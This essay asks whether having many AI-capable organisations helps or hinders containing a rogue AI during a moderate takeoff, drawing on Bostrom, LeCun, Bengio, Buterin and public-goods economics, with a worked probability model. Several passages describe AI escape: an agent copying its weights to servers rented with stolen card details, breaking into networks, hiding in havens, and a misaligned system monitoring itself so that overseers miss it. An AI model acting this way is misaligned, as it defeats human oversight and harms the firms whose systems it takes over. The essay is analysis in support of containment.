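# Whether widely distributed AI capability helps contain a misaligned system under moderate takeoff

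## What is being asked, and the terms needed

AI capability is distributed when many independent companies, states and other organisations have advanced AI, and concentrated when only one or a few do. AI safety researchers disagree about which is safer. Part of their disagreement is about accidents in which an AI system starts working towards something its makers never intended, and somebody has to find and stop it. Many organisations with advanced AI might do that better than a few, but they might also mostly add places where such a system can arise and hide.

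Suppose a software firm runs an AI agent, a model that uses computers to work through long tasks by itself. The agent copies its own parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto servers it has rented with stolen card details. The copies open more accounts, and some start breaking into other firms' networks to get more machines. If only three organisations in the world have AI good enough to recognise what is happening, quite possibly none of them is looking at those networks. If thirty have it, one may well be the hosting company that rented out the servers. But if each of the thirty also trains and runs AI that capable, the episode could have begun in any of thirty places, and there are many more data centres where a copy could keep running after the first host shuts it down.

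A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. It need not be malicious, and many misaligned systems would be merely annoying, such as a customer-service model that has learned to end calls quickly instead of solving the caller's problem. A misaligned system becomes a rogue AI when it acts outside its operators' control, whether on their machines or on somebody else's. A recent case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading or acting further by cutting off its access and computing power and removing its copies. This is a modest aim, because a contained system is still misaligned, and whatever in its training produced the unwanted goals may produce them again in the next model.

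A criminal using an obedient model is a different problem from a misaligned system, but in the first hours defenders may see the same stolen passwords and odd traffic in either case and be unable to tell which they face.

### Takeoff speeds

How much time people have to respond depends on how quickly AI is improving when the trouble starts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long takeoff would take, meaning the transition from a machine of roughly human ability to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists his three speeds: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything odd, so it would depend entirely on earlier preparations. A slow takeoff gives people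 ample time to adapt. *Superintelligence* (2020), another reader's chapter notes, paraphrases the moderate case as leaving some capacity to respond, but not enough for people to be confident in the response.

*What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, illustrates moderate takeoff with invented dates. Computers match the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and far surpass him by 2060. In the slow scenario, the step from average human to Einstein alone takes fifty years.

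Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimisation power applied to it (roughly, skilled effort) divided by its recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. In symbols, dI/dt = P/R. While people do the work, P depends on budgets and staff. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself does most of the work, so P grows with I. If P = cI and R is constant, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.7R/c. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. The same feedback loop can therefore produce a takeoff of weeks or of decades, depending on c and R, which are very hard to measure in advance.

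Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. The summary's writer did not think the argument held. A commenter there identified the weak point, which is that more effort going into AI is far from one project rivalling the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve. The dispute matters for distribution because a project that reached crossover alone would leave the others behind and concentrate capability, whatever anybody had planned. If progress keeps depending on chips, data and ideas from everywhere, many organisations should advance more or less together.

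The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth instead. According to the research group AI Impacts, he counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff can meet this test and still be quick, as a commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* showed with an example. In it, AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The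 takeoff therefore just counts as slow by Christiano's test, although AI output went from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. By Bostrom's definition, which uses calendar time, it is moderate. The commenter put the chance of a takeoff too fast to count as slow by Christiano's test at 40 to 50 per cent, up from an earlier 30.

The number of capable organisations matters most in a moderate takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it over months or a few years. If takeoff lasts hours, organisations have no time to coordinate, however many there are, and only automatic defences that are already running would help. Over decades, societies can change a bad distribution of capability by negotiating treaties, licensing developers, setting up agencies and finding out whether the agencies work. Months or a few years give people time to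 act, but mostly through companies, agencies and agreements that already exist. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rapid AI progress in general would force decisions much faster than human institutions normally make them. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna has compared a gradual takeoff to pandemics, which put institutions under the same sort of strain.

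Individual incidents can unfold quickly even in a moderate takeoff. Capability may take a year to climb while a particular rogue AI copies itself in an afternoon. Over that year, defenders have a chance to learn from earlier, weaker incidents, and their own AI has time to improve.

### Four kinds of distribution

"Distributed" can describe who builds advanced AI, who uses it to watch for misaligned systems, who can act on a warning, and where it can run. AI can easily be distributed in one of these senses and concentrated in another. For example, one company might train a model that ten thousand security teams use, or thirty builders might all rent their machines from the same four cloud companies.

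Builders are the companies and state laboratories that train capable models, and frontier developers are the builders that train the most capable ones. Each additional builder adds another chance for a misaligned system to arise, but also adds expertise and models that can be used to check other builders' models. Watchers only need to use a capable model. A bank's security team, for example, can buy access to one or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can copy and run on their own machines. Open weights allow any number of watchers, but also any number of operators who might lose control of a copy.

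The power to act is scarcer. A university group that spots the rented servers cannot close the accounts or order a data centre abroad to switch off a rack. Developers, hosting companies, network operators, courts and governments hold that power, and other people do not gain it by getting access to good AI.

Where a rogue AI could hide depends on the hardware it needs. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is dozens of times what a home computer has but fits on one or two large AI servers. A rogue AI of this size would therefore be too large for a laptop but could hide in an ordinary data centre. A haven is a jurisdiction, company or network where a rogue AI could keep running because nobody there can or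 will stop it.

### The stages of a response

Responders have to notice the escaped model, trace it, share a warning, cut the model off and clean up after it. In the case of the rented servers, noticing means that someone sees a burst of new accounts or an odd flow of data and recognizes that an escaped model is behind it. Tracing means finding out which model it is, whose it was, and which accounts and machines it got out through. Responders need to know the source because the developer may be the only party that knows what the model can do, and because the original, if it is still running, can keep making copies. Sharing means warning people who can act and giving them evidence they can check themselves.

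Cutting the system off is containment in the strict sense. Hosts close accounts and switch off machines, network operators block traffic, and everyone affected changes passwords. Cleaning up takes longer, because someone has to search for dormant copies, replace every credential the system may have read, inspect the software it may have altered, and decide when to conclude that nothing is left. If a copy turns up weeks later, everyone has to return to tracing.

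More watchers mainly help with noticing the problem, because one alert observer is enough to start a response. But more independent organisations also mean more people to tell, some of whom will wonder whether a competitor's warning is a trick. The cut-off also has to reach every machine that holds a copy. If twenty-nine hosts out of thirty act at once, the rogue AI is still running on the thirtieth. Gains at one stage can thus be lost at another. With three capable organisations, it might take ten days to notice and two to do everything up to the cut-off, while with thirty it might take one day to notice and fifteen for the rest. In this invented example, the thirty organisations notice nine days sooner but finish four days later.

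### The spread of capability at the end of 2026

The actual number is currently somewhere between three and thirty, with three American companies in the lead. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a score of 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the same publication.

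The open-weight developers are behind them, and the strongest of these are Chinese. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Franzen lists models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those Kimi overtook. Amazon and the Chinese company Z.ai bring the number of developers at or near the frontier to nine.

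Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in general capability between open-weight and proprietary models as of 3 December. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Major open-weight releases since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind.

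Other measures give longer lags. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's index over the first five months of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap of 8 points is about the difference Epoch AI found between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and is also the difference between Google's October score and Anthropic's November score. *How far behind are open models* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which suggests that some open-weight scores partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

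Hacking is the most relevant skill for containment, since a rogue AI would need it to spread and defenders need it to understand what they are seeing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has roughly held since. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes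 with Z.ai, but Epoch's cyber index also rates the two models similarly, with 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3. AISI points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

All these lags are measured from public releases. The leading developers also hold stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka allows that private models may have reached the same scores earlier, so the true lags are longer than these figures. Hardware is even more concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else.

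A lag of a few months matters little while progress is slow but a great deal during a takeoff. Suppose the useful output of the best model doubles every D months and open-weight models follow L months behind. The best model's output is then 2^(L/D) times that of the best open-weight model. With a four-month lag, the best model produces about 26 per cent more if output doubles every year, and 16 times as much if it doubles every month. If developers also keep each new model to themselves for two months, the 16 becomes 64. Who is at a disadvantage depends on where the rogue AI comes from. If it starts as an open-weight model that somebody has lost control of, the frontier developers have much better tools than it does. If it starts inside a frontier developer, watchers who rely on open-weight models face a system far ahead of their own, no matter how many watchers there are.

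## The arguments for and against relying on many AI-capable actors

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs, expects well-behaved AI systems to keep any rogue one in check. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that human-level AI will come gradually, after machines about as clever as a cat or a parrot, and that many groups will build it. He expects some of them to make systems that people can control. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, because engineers change employers and rivals invest once they know that something can be done. He concludes that bad people will not have better technology than good people, and that if one system goes rogue, people can use the others against it as "smart AI police".

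His example of a breakthrough that spread was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Others reproduced it within three months, about the same lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the premise has held up well. But even a lag that short matters in a quick takeoff, and when a system escapes from the leading developer, the only equally capable systems may be other copies of the same model.

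LeCun's AI police must themselves be controllable, but in the same interview he called large language models, the technology behind almost all leading AI systems, uncontrollable. He hoped instead for what he calls objective-driven AI, which would choose its answers by optimising a stated goal that includes limits such as obedience to humans. Defenders in 2026, however, mostly have language models. He has since softened his criticism of them. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In the same talk, he said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters a lot for containment, because a rogue AI would spread by breaking into software.

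LeCun also counts on plenty of warning. In 2024 he thought human-level AI was at least a decade away and probably much more. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* covers his 2023 argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, in which LeCun held that, at worst, people would fail to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. One commenter took him to be ruling out even takeoffs that last months, and put the chance of those at more than 10 per cent. The commenter thought the amount of warning was the most useful thing for technical experts to debate. If there are many independent builders, each has to decide not to deploy, and they may have little time to agree.

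Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments that are supposed to hold agents, and says many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, that is a reason to want fewer actors building agents, since each one adds another sandbox, but not a reason to want fewer actors monitoring them.

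### A network of defensive laboratories

Bengio (2023) also wants many laboratories, but he wants them to keep secrets. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that regulation has limits because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies under competitive pressure will skimp on safety, and criminals will ignore the law. He considers even a tiny chance of catastrophe unacceptable, so he argues that humanity needs a Plan B and that it makes sense to use smarter-than-human AI against a smarter-than-human enemy. But nobody knows how to guarantee that such AI is safe, so a defender's own system could go rogue.

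Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories across several democracies, funded mostly with public money and independent of any one government, whose only mission would be defence against rogue AI. The laboratories would share their progress with one another, so if one of them lost control of a system, that system would face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. A rogue AI from a laboratory far ahead of the rest would face none. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio likened the laboratories to academic ones, except that their research would be classified. A rogue AI could read any defence published on the internet, and its makers would probably have built it from the latest published research, so keeping advances unpublished would help the defenders stay ahead.

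LeCun, however, argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the more secretive researchers become, the more they slow themselves down. He says that good scientists avoid employers who forbid them to publish, and that people whose work outsiders can't check tend to fool themselves. If he is right, Bengio's laboratories might fall behind the research they are meant to beat.

Sharing within the network could also give a rogue AI from one member knowledge of all the others' defensive methods, and laboratories that build on each other's work can inherit the same mistakes. The promise of equal capability covers only members, and in 2026 the strongest models belong to commercial developers, which have no obligation to share anything with the network.

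The only laboratory so far is LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build advanced AI that people can trust. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. Bengio now puts more weight on restraining those who build AI, with controls like those on nuclear arms. This fits a worry he raised in 2023 in *How rogue AIs may arise*, that knowing how to build safe superintelligent AI would not by itself stop anyone from building a rogue one.

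### Spreading defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses more on which technologies people develop than on who has the best model. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that some technologies favour defence and others favour attack, and that people can live safely without a powerful central authority where defence is easy. He wants to speed up defensive technologies, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive or decentralised and acc for acceleration. Secure software would help contain a rogue AI even before anybody noticed it, because the AI could take over fewer machines.

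The difficulty is timing, because an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. A hospital may take months to install a repair that an attacker can work around in an afternoon. In July 2025, Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI kills humanity. He objected that the scenario shows the leading AI improving enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but even with better AI, somebody still has to install the defences.

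Buterin himself has acknowledged that defence may come too late. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became acute. Large AI machines would need regular authorisation from several international bodies, which could approve either all the machines or none of them. Despite Buterin's support for decentralisation, this scheme would centralise a great deal of power, though not in any single government.

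In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against keeping capable AI in a few hands. They say nonproliferation is hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and the cost of training a given level of capability falls, and the policy fails once anyone else has the technology. It also leads society to rely on a few models, whose flaws then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning many independent layers of protection that limit the damage when one fails.

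Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on AI changing the world over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That gives resilience time to grow, much as it did with earlier technologies. Under moderate takeoff that time is missing, and slow adoption by organisations would not hold back a rogue AI. In late 2025, they wrote in a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027* that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. However, their objections to nonproliferation do not all depend on slow change. Weights can leak even when change is fast, and possibly more easily because people are rushing.

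### When one failure is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home. States cannot reliably stop every individual, nothing can reliably make all states cooperate, and among billions of people some would use the weapon. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually bring such devastation unless these conditions change, for example through much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

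If advanced AI were a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, each additional builder would add to the danger, even if most meant well. The least careful builder would determine the outcome for everyone, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse. AI is worse than a home-made bomb in one respect, because a misaligned system can do harm that nobody intended.

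Whether a single escape would be enough to cause disaster depends on when it happens. People can probably recover and learn from the escape of a system somewhat weaker than their defences, but they may not recover if the system is far beyond human ability. A moderate takeoff includes both situations, perhaps only a year apart, so a number of builders that is tolerable at the start could be disastrous near the end.

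Bostrom was wary of his own remedies because the surveillance needed to police every individual would also be useful to a tyrant. In a 2025 paper, he considered a much looser arrangement, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop the most advanced AI within a framework set by government, and people around the world could buy shares in them. This would spread ownership even if only a few companies developed the AI, but shareholders could not shut down a system themselves.

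Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and letting rival states deter each other from racing for dominance. A state that races may lose control of its AI, which endangers everybody, or keep control of it, which threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, through covert cyberattacks on its training runs or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. If every state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they want governments to track advanced chips, developers to protect model weights from theft, and companies to block malicious use.

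Deterrence can at most persuade leaders to take fewer risks before a rogue AI escapes, since threats do nothing to the AI itself afterwards. But the means of carrying out the threat might still be useful then. A state that can watch and disable a rival's data centre could also shut down a rogue AI there if the host state would not, though the host might take this for an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count monitoring rival projects and setting thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, for which purely technical fixes are not enough. Sabotage also works better against a project in a few large buildings than against copies of an AI scattered over rented servers. Their scheme therefore supports having few builders, but it needs at least two capable states, because a lone one would have no rival to fear.

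### The shrinking lead

A comment on Krakovna's 2020 post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, makes a different argument against relying on many actors, one that applies even if most of them have aligned systems. The commenter reasoned that the first aligned system would soon be far ahead of any unaligned one in a fast takeoff, but that the same head start would matter less in a slower one. Aligned systems would also be at a disadvantage because their developers spend effort on checks and give up some effective but unsafe methods. Institutions would therefore have to prevent unaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, until aligned ones had the lead they need.

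The formula for the open-weight lag applies here. Suppose aligned systems lead by L months, useful output doubles every D months, and alignment overhead takes a share t of the output. On equal hardware, aligned systems produce (1 − t) × 2^(L/D) times as much as unaligned ones, so they stay ahead only if t < 1 − 2^(−L/D). With a four-month lead and output doubling every year, an overhead of 21 per cent uses up the whole advantage. If output doubles every month, the same lead offsets an overhead of almost 94 per cent.

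The comparison assumes equal hardware, which may be the weakest part of the argument. A rogue AI on stolen accounts might have a hundredth of the machines available to its opponents, who could then absorb a large overhead even without a lead. Having many defenders ought to help most in this situation. But a hundred times the machines might not be enough if defence takes a thousand times as much hardware as attack, or if most of those machines are busy with something else. The overhead might also be small. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so developers have commercial reasons to pay for at least some of the work needed to achieve that.

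A slower takeoff also gives researchers time to study weaker systems before any of them can cause a catastrophe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* weighs this advantage against researchers' tendency to evaluate gradual changes less carefully. People may halt a project that has an obvious danger point, such as the first test of a bomb, but if capability increases gradually, they are more likely to take each small step without carefully evaluating it. Krakovna doubted that slow takeoff would be much safer than fast takeoff without more competent institutions. The shrinking-lead argument supports her doubt, because it holds that aligned systems will eventually gain the advantage only if the misaligned system is contained. LeCun instead argues that the aligned systems' advantage is what would contain it.

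### Power without a check

LeCun considers concentrated control of AI the greatest danger. He fears that a few companies with closed systems would control what everybody reads and hears, and that people would accept this in the name of security. Bengio, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else here, also fears concentrated power. He wrote in 2023 that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may hold excessive power. This made him uneasy about licensing and about limits on the open release of very powerful models. Even a monopoly held by a democratic country worried him, because a single political upheaval there could endanger all of humanity.

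Some supporters of a monopoly reply that it need not be so bad for ordinary people. If AI made goods extremely cheap, a few rulers with a little goodwill could give everyone a comfortable life at small cost to themselves. But this offers people little security, and none if the rulers lose control of their AI, since a misaligned system may have no goodwill.

A misaligned system is harder to contain when only one company can build advanced AI, because no outsider is equally able to spot the company's mistakes. Suppose the company's AI writes its software, reviews that software for flaws, and monitors the servers it runs on. If the AI is misaligned, the staff may be the only people able to notice, and they would be using tools the AI helped make. Outsiders with much weaker models might see odd network traffic but accept the company's explanation. A misaligned system has fewer chances to arise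 under a monopoly, but if one does, it may face no opposition.

A single actor can move quickly because it has nobody to persuade. Bengio concedes that a dictator may act faster than a democracy, but thinks dictators settle too confidently on one interpretation of events. When nobody yet knows what has escaped, such overconfidence could lead a single actor to shut down the wrong machines.

### Few builders and many defenders

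Watching requires only the use of a capable model, so the world could in principle have few builders and thousands of defenders. Having few builders is desirable because builders create the risk and because a small group is easier to coordinate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the point about coordination for the present, when there are only a handful of frontier laboratories. Their number could grow if profits rise, entry becomes cheaper, followers catch up, or staff leave to start rivals. These changes would tend to happen without anyone deciding to have more builders, so keeping the number low would take deliberate effort.

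In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes several developers approaching very powerful AI, some cautious and some not. A mistake by any of them could be catastrophic for everyone. A cautious developer that stopped would leave the field to the others, so Karnofsky would have it work on alignment, look for evidence of danger and share that evidence, and be selective about what else it shares. Once its systems were safe enough, it would use them to protect everyone, for example by repairing security flaws and helping to monitor for dangerous projects. A dangerous AI that appeared later would then have fewer opportunities to cause harm.

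The plan depends on having developers at the front who really are cautious. Every developer has a reason to think it is the careful one, and if they all race on that basis, they create the situation the plan was meant to handle. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained in September 2026 that the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race. Bengio and Karnofsky have also drawn opposite conclusions about where careful people should work. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In October 2026, Bengio used an appeal in the newsletter Transformer to urge frontier-company staff who put safety first to leave. If they did, outside observers might gain expertise, but the companies would lose some of the people most likely to notice a problem early.

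Defenders in this arrangement also depend on the builders for their tools. Builders or governments can withhold the best models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts how complaints about this helped bring about an alliance of more than 40 organisations for open AI security tools after the July 2026 intrusion. And if ten thousand security teams use the same model, they may all miss the same thing. This risk is greatest when the rogue AI is a version of that model, because the model would then, in effect, have to flag its own behaviour as suspicious. Three or four independent builders would give defenders alternatives, provided the builders' models fail in different ways.

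## How the number of actors enters the odds of containment

Adding people to a job can make it more or less likely to succeed, depending on the job. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked this out in 1983 for public goods, which benefit everyone once they exist, including those who did nothing to provide them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and explains it with city walls. If a city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good mason can protect everybody. Defence is then a best-shot task, which succeeds if the best single actor succeeds. It becomes a weakest-link task, which fails if any one actor fails, when the city has a single wall and attackers climb over at the lowest point, because one bad mason can undo everyone else's work.

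The actors in Varian's model decide how hard to work by comparing the value of success to them, v, with their cost of effort, c. In a best-shot task, only the actor with the highest v/c works, and the others free-ride, enjoying the benefit without contributing. In a weakest-link task, nobody gains by working harder than the least willing actor, so the actor with the lowest v/c sets the level for all. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain members, because larger groups are more likely to include somebody very unwilling. If all the members are identical, their number makes no difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed experimentally that people free-ride most in best-shot tasks and least in weakest-link ones.

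The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly's 2009 review of the same title describes Barrett's spectrum, from goods that one country can supply alone to goods that need every country. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett uses asteroid deflection as an example of a job for one country, which would gain enough to pay the whole cost itself. Eradicating smallpox required every country.

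Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) examined why weakest-link tasks go wrong, with bioterrorism as one example. A pathogen that escapes anywhere endangers everyone, but a country that prevents a release gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot count on other countries to be as careful. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Governments facing a rogue AI might similarly protect their own networks and do little about havens abroad.

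How to deal with the last country holding out depends on its reasons. If it would gain by joining once everyone else has, Barrett treats the problem as one of coordination, and good information about what others are doing may be enough. If it would still prefer to stay out, somebody has to pay it to join or penalise it for staying out. If it is willing but too poor, it needs help. For companies, Varian finds that the right liability rule depends on the type of task. In weakest-link tasks, making a company pay whenever something goes wrong does not generally produce the right amount of effort, but making it pay only if it fell below a fixed standard of care can do so.

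Anomaly complains that Barrett stretches the theory to cover things not everybody wants, such as a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. Closing havens could run into the same problem, because a government that earned money from a rogue AI's businesses might not see shutting the AI down as a benefit.

Noticing a rogue AI is close to a best-shot task, in which success depends on the most capable actor. Closing havens and cleaning up are weakest-link tasks, in which it depends on the least capable. Tracing is somewhere in between, because one skilled investigator may be enough, but only if the developer hands over its records. Preventing an escape in the first place is also a weakest-link task, and the chance that at least one developer fails grows with the number of developers.

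### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over some period each builder has a 1 per cent chance of producing a rogue AI, each watcher has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it in time, and each possible haven has a 98 per cent chance of closing in time. If all these chances are independent, then with b builders, w watchers and h possible havens:

- Origin = 1 − 0.99^b
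- Noticed = 1 − 0.8^w
- Closed = 0.98^h
- Uncontained outbreak = origin × (1 − noticed × closed)

The last line multiplies noticed by closed because containment needs both.

| Builders | Watchers | Possible havens | Origin | Noticed | Closed | Uncontained outbreak | Same, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0% | 48.8% | 94.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
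| 30 | 30 | 30 | 26.0% | 99.9% | 54.5% | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 3.0% | 48.8% | 54.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 3.0% | 99.9% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 3.0% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 26.0% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 1.6% | 8.9% |

Increasing the number of each kind of actor from three to thirty makes an uncontained outbreak about seven times as likely, even though somebody is almost certain to notice. Most of the increase comes from the additional builders. With three builders and thirty of every other kind of actor, the risk is 1.4 per cent, slightly lower than with three of each.

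The world has many data centres whatever anyone decides about AI, so the rows with thirty possible havens are probably more realistic. In those rows, going from three watchers to thirty cuts the risk by more than a third, from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from the first watchers added, because ten watchers already notice 89 per cent of the time and the next twenty can raise that by at most 11 percentage points.

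The last column allows for a shared blind spot that makes all the watchers miss the rogue AI together. This could happen if they all used the same model. A 30 per cent chance of one reduces "noticed" to 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^w), which cannot exceed 70 per cent however many watchers there are. The largest proportional rise in risk, almost sixfold from 0.18 to 1.0 per cent, is in the arrangement that looked best, with three builders, thirty watchers and three possible havens, because it depended so heavily on watchers noticing the AI. More watchers still help, but less than before. The 30 per cent figure is invented, like the other inputs, though researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

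The result is extremely sensitive to the assumption that each possible haven closes 98 per cent of the time. If the figure is 99.9 per cent and there is no shared blind spot, the risk is 0.8 per cent with thirty of each and 1.5 per cent with three of each, so the larger world becomes safer. The two risks are equal when the figure is about 99.8 per cent. With the blind spot, the larger world is worse off even if every haven always closes, with a risk of 7.8 per cent against 2.0. The 1 per cent chance for each builder affects the comparison much less. Cutting it to 0.1 per cent lowers every risk by a factor of about nine or ten, but the risk with thirty of each is still roughly eight times the risk with three.

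Whether actors fail independently also matters, and it affects watching for a rogue AI and closing havens to it in opposite ways. Watchers are less useful if they tend to fail together. But if thirty possible havens all rent their machines from the same four cloud companies, and each company either shuts the rogue AI out everywhere or fails everywhere, only those four companies have to succeed. The chance of closing every haven then rises from 54.5 to 92 per cent. Concentration in the cloud industry might therefore help containment, at least if the cloud companies respond well.

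The formula also requires every possible haven to close, as though the rogue AI had already reached all thirty. If somebody notices early, the AI may have reached only five. The chance of closing those five is 90 per cent, which lowers the risk with thirty builders and thirty watchers from 11.8 to 2.5 per cent. Because the formula ignores timing, it undervalues watchers who speed up the response. On the other hand, it counts several escapes as one, although thirty builders have a 3.6 per cent chance of producing at least two.

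Finally, each actor in the example behaves the same way no matter how many others there are. The free-riding that Harrison and Hirshleifer observed suggests that watchers would become less diligent as their number grew. If thirty watchers each relied on the others, and each one's chance of noticing fell from 20 to 2.2 per cent, the group would be no more likely to notice than three watchers at 20 per cent. Builders might also become less careful if more rivals made the race more frantic.

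### Mistakes made in good faith

A rogue AI can result from a deliberate decision as well as from an accident. A builder might publish a model's weights, or give an agent access to the internet, sincerely believing this is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member wants what is best for all and takes the step if they judge it beneficial. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if even one member wrongly judges it beneficial. When each of N members has an independent chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

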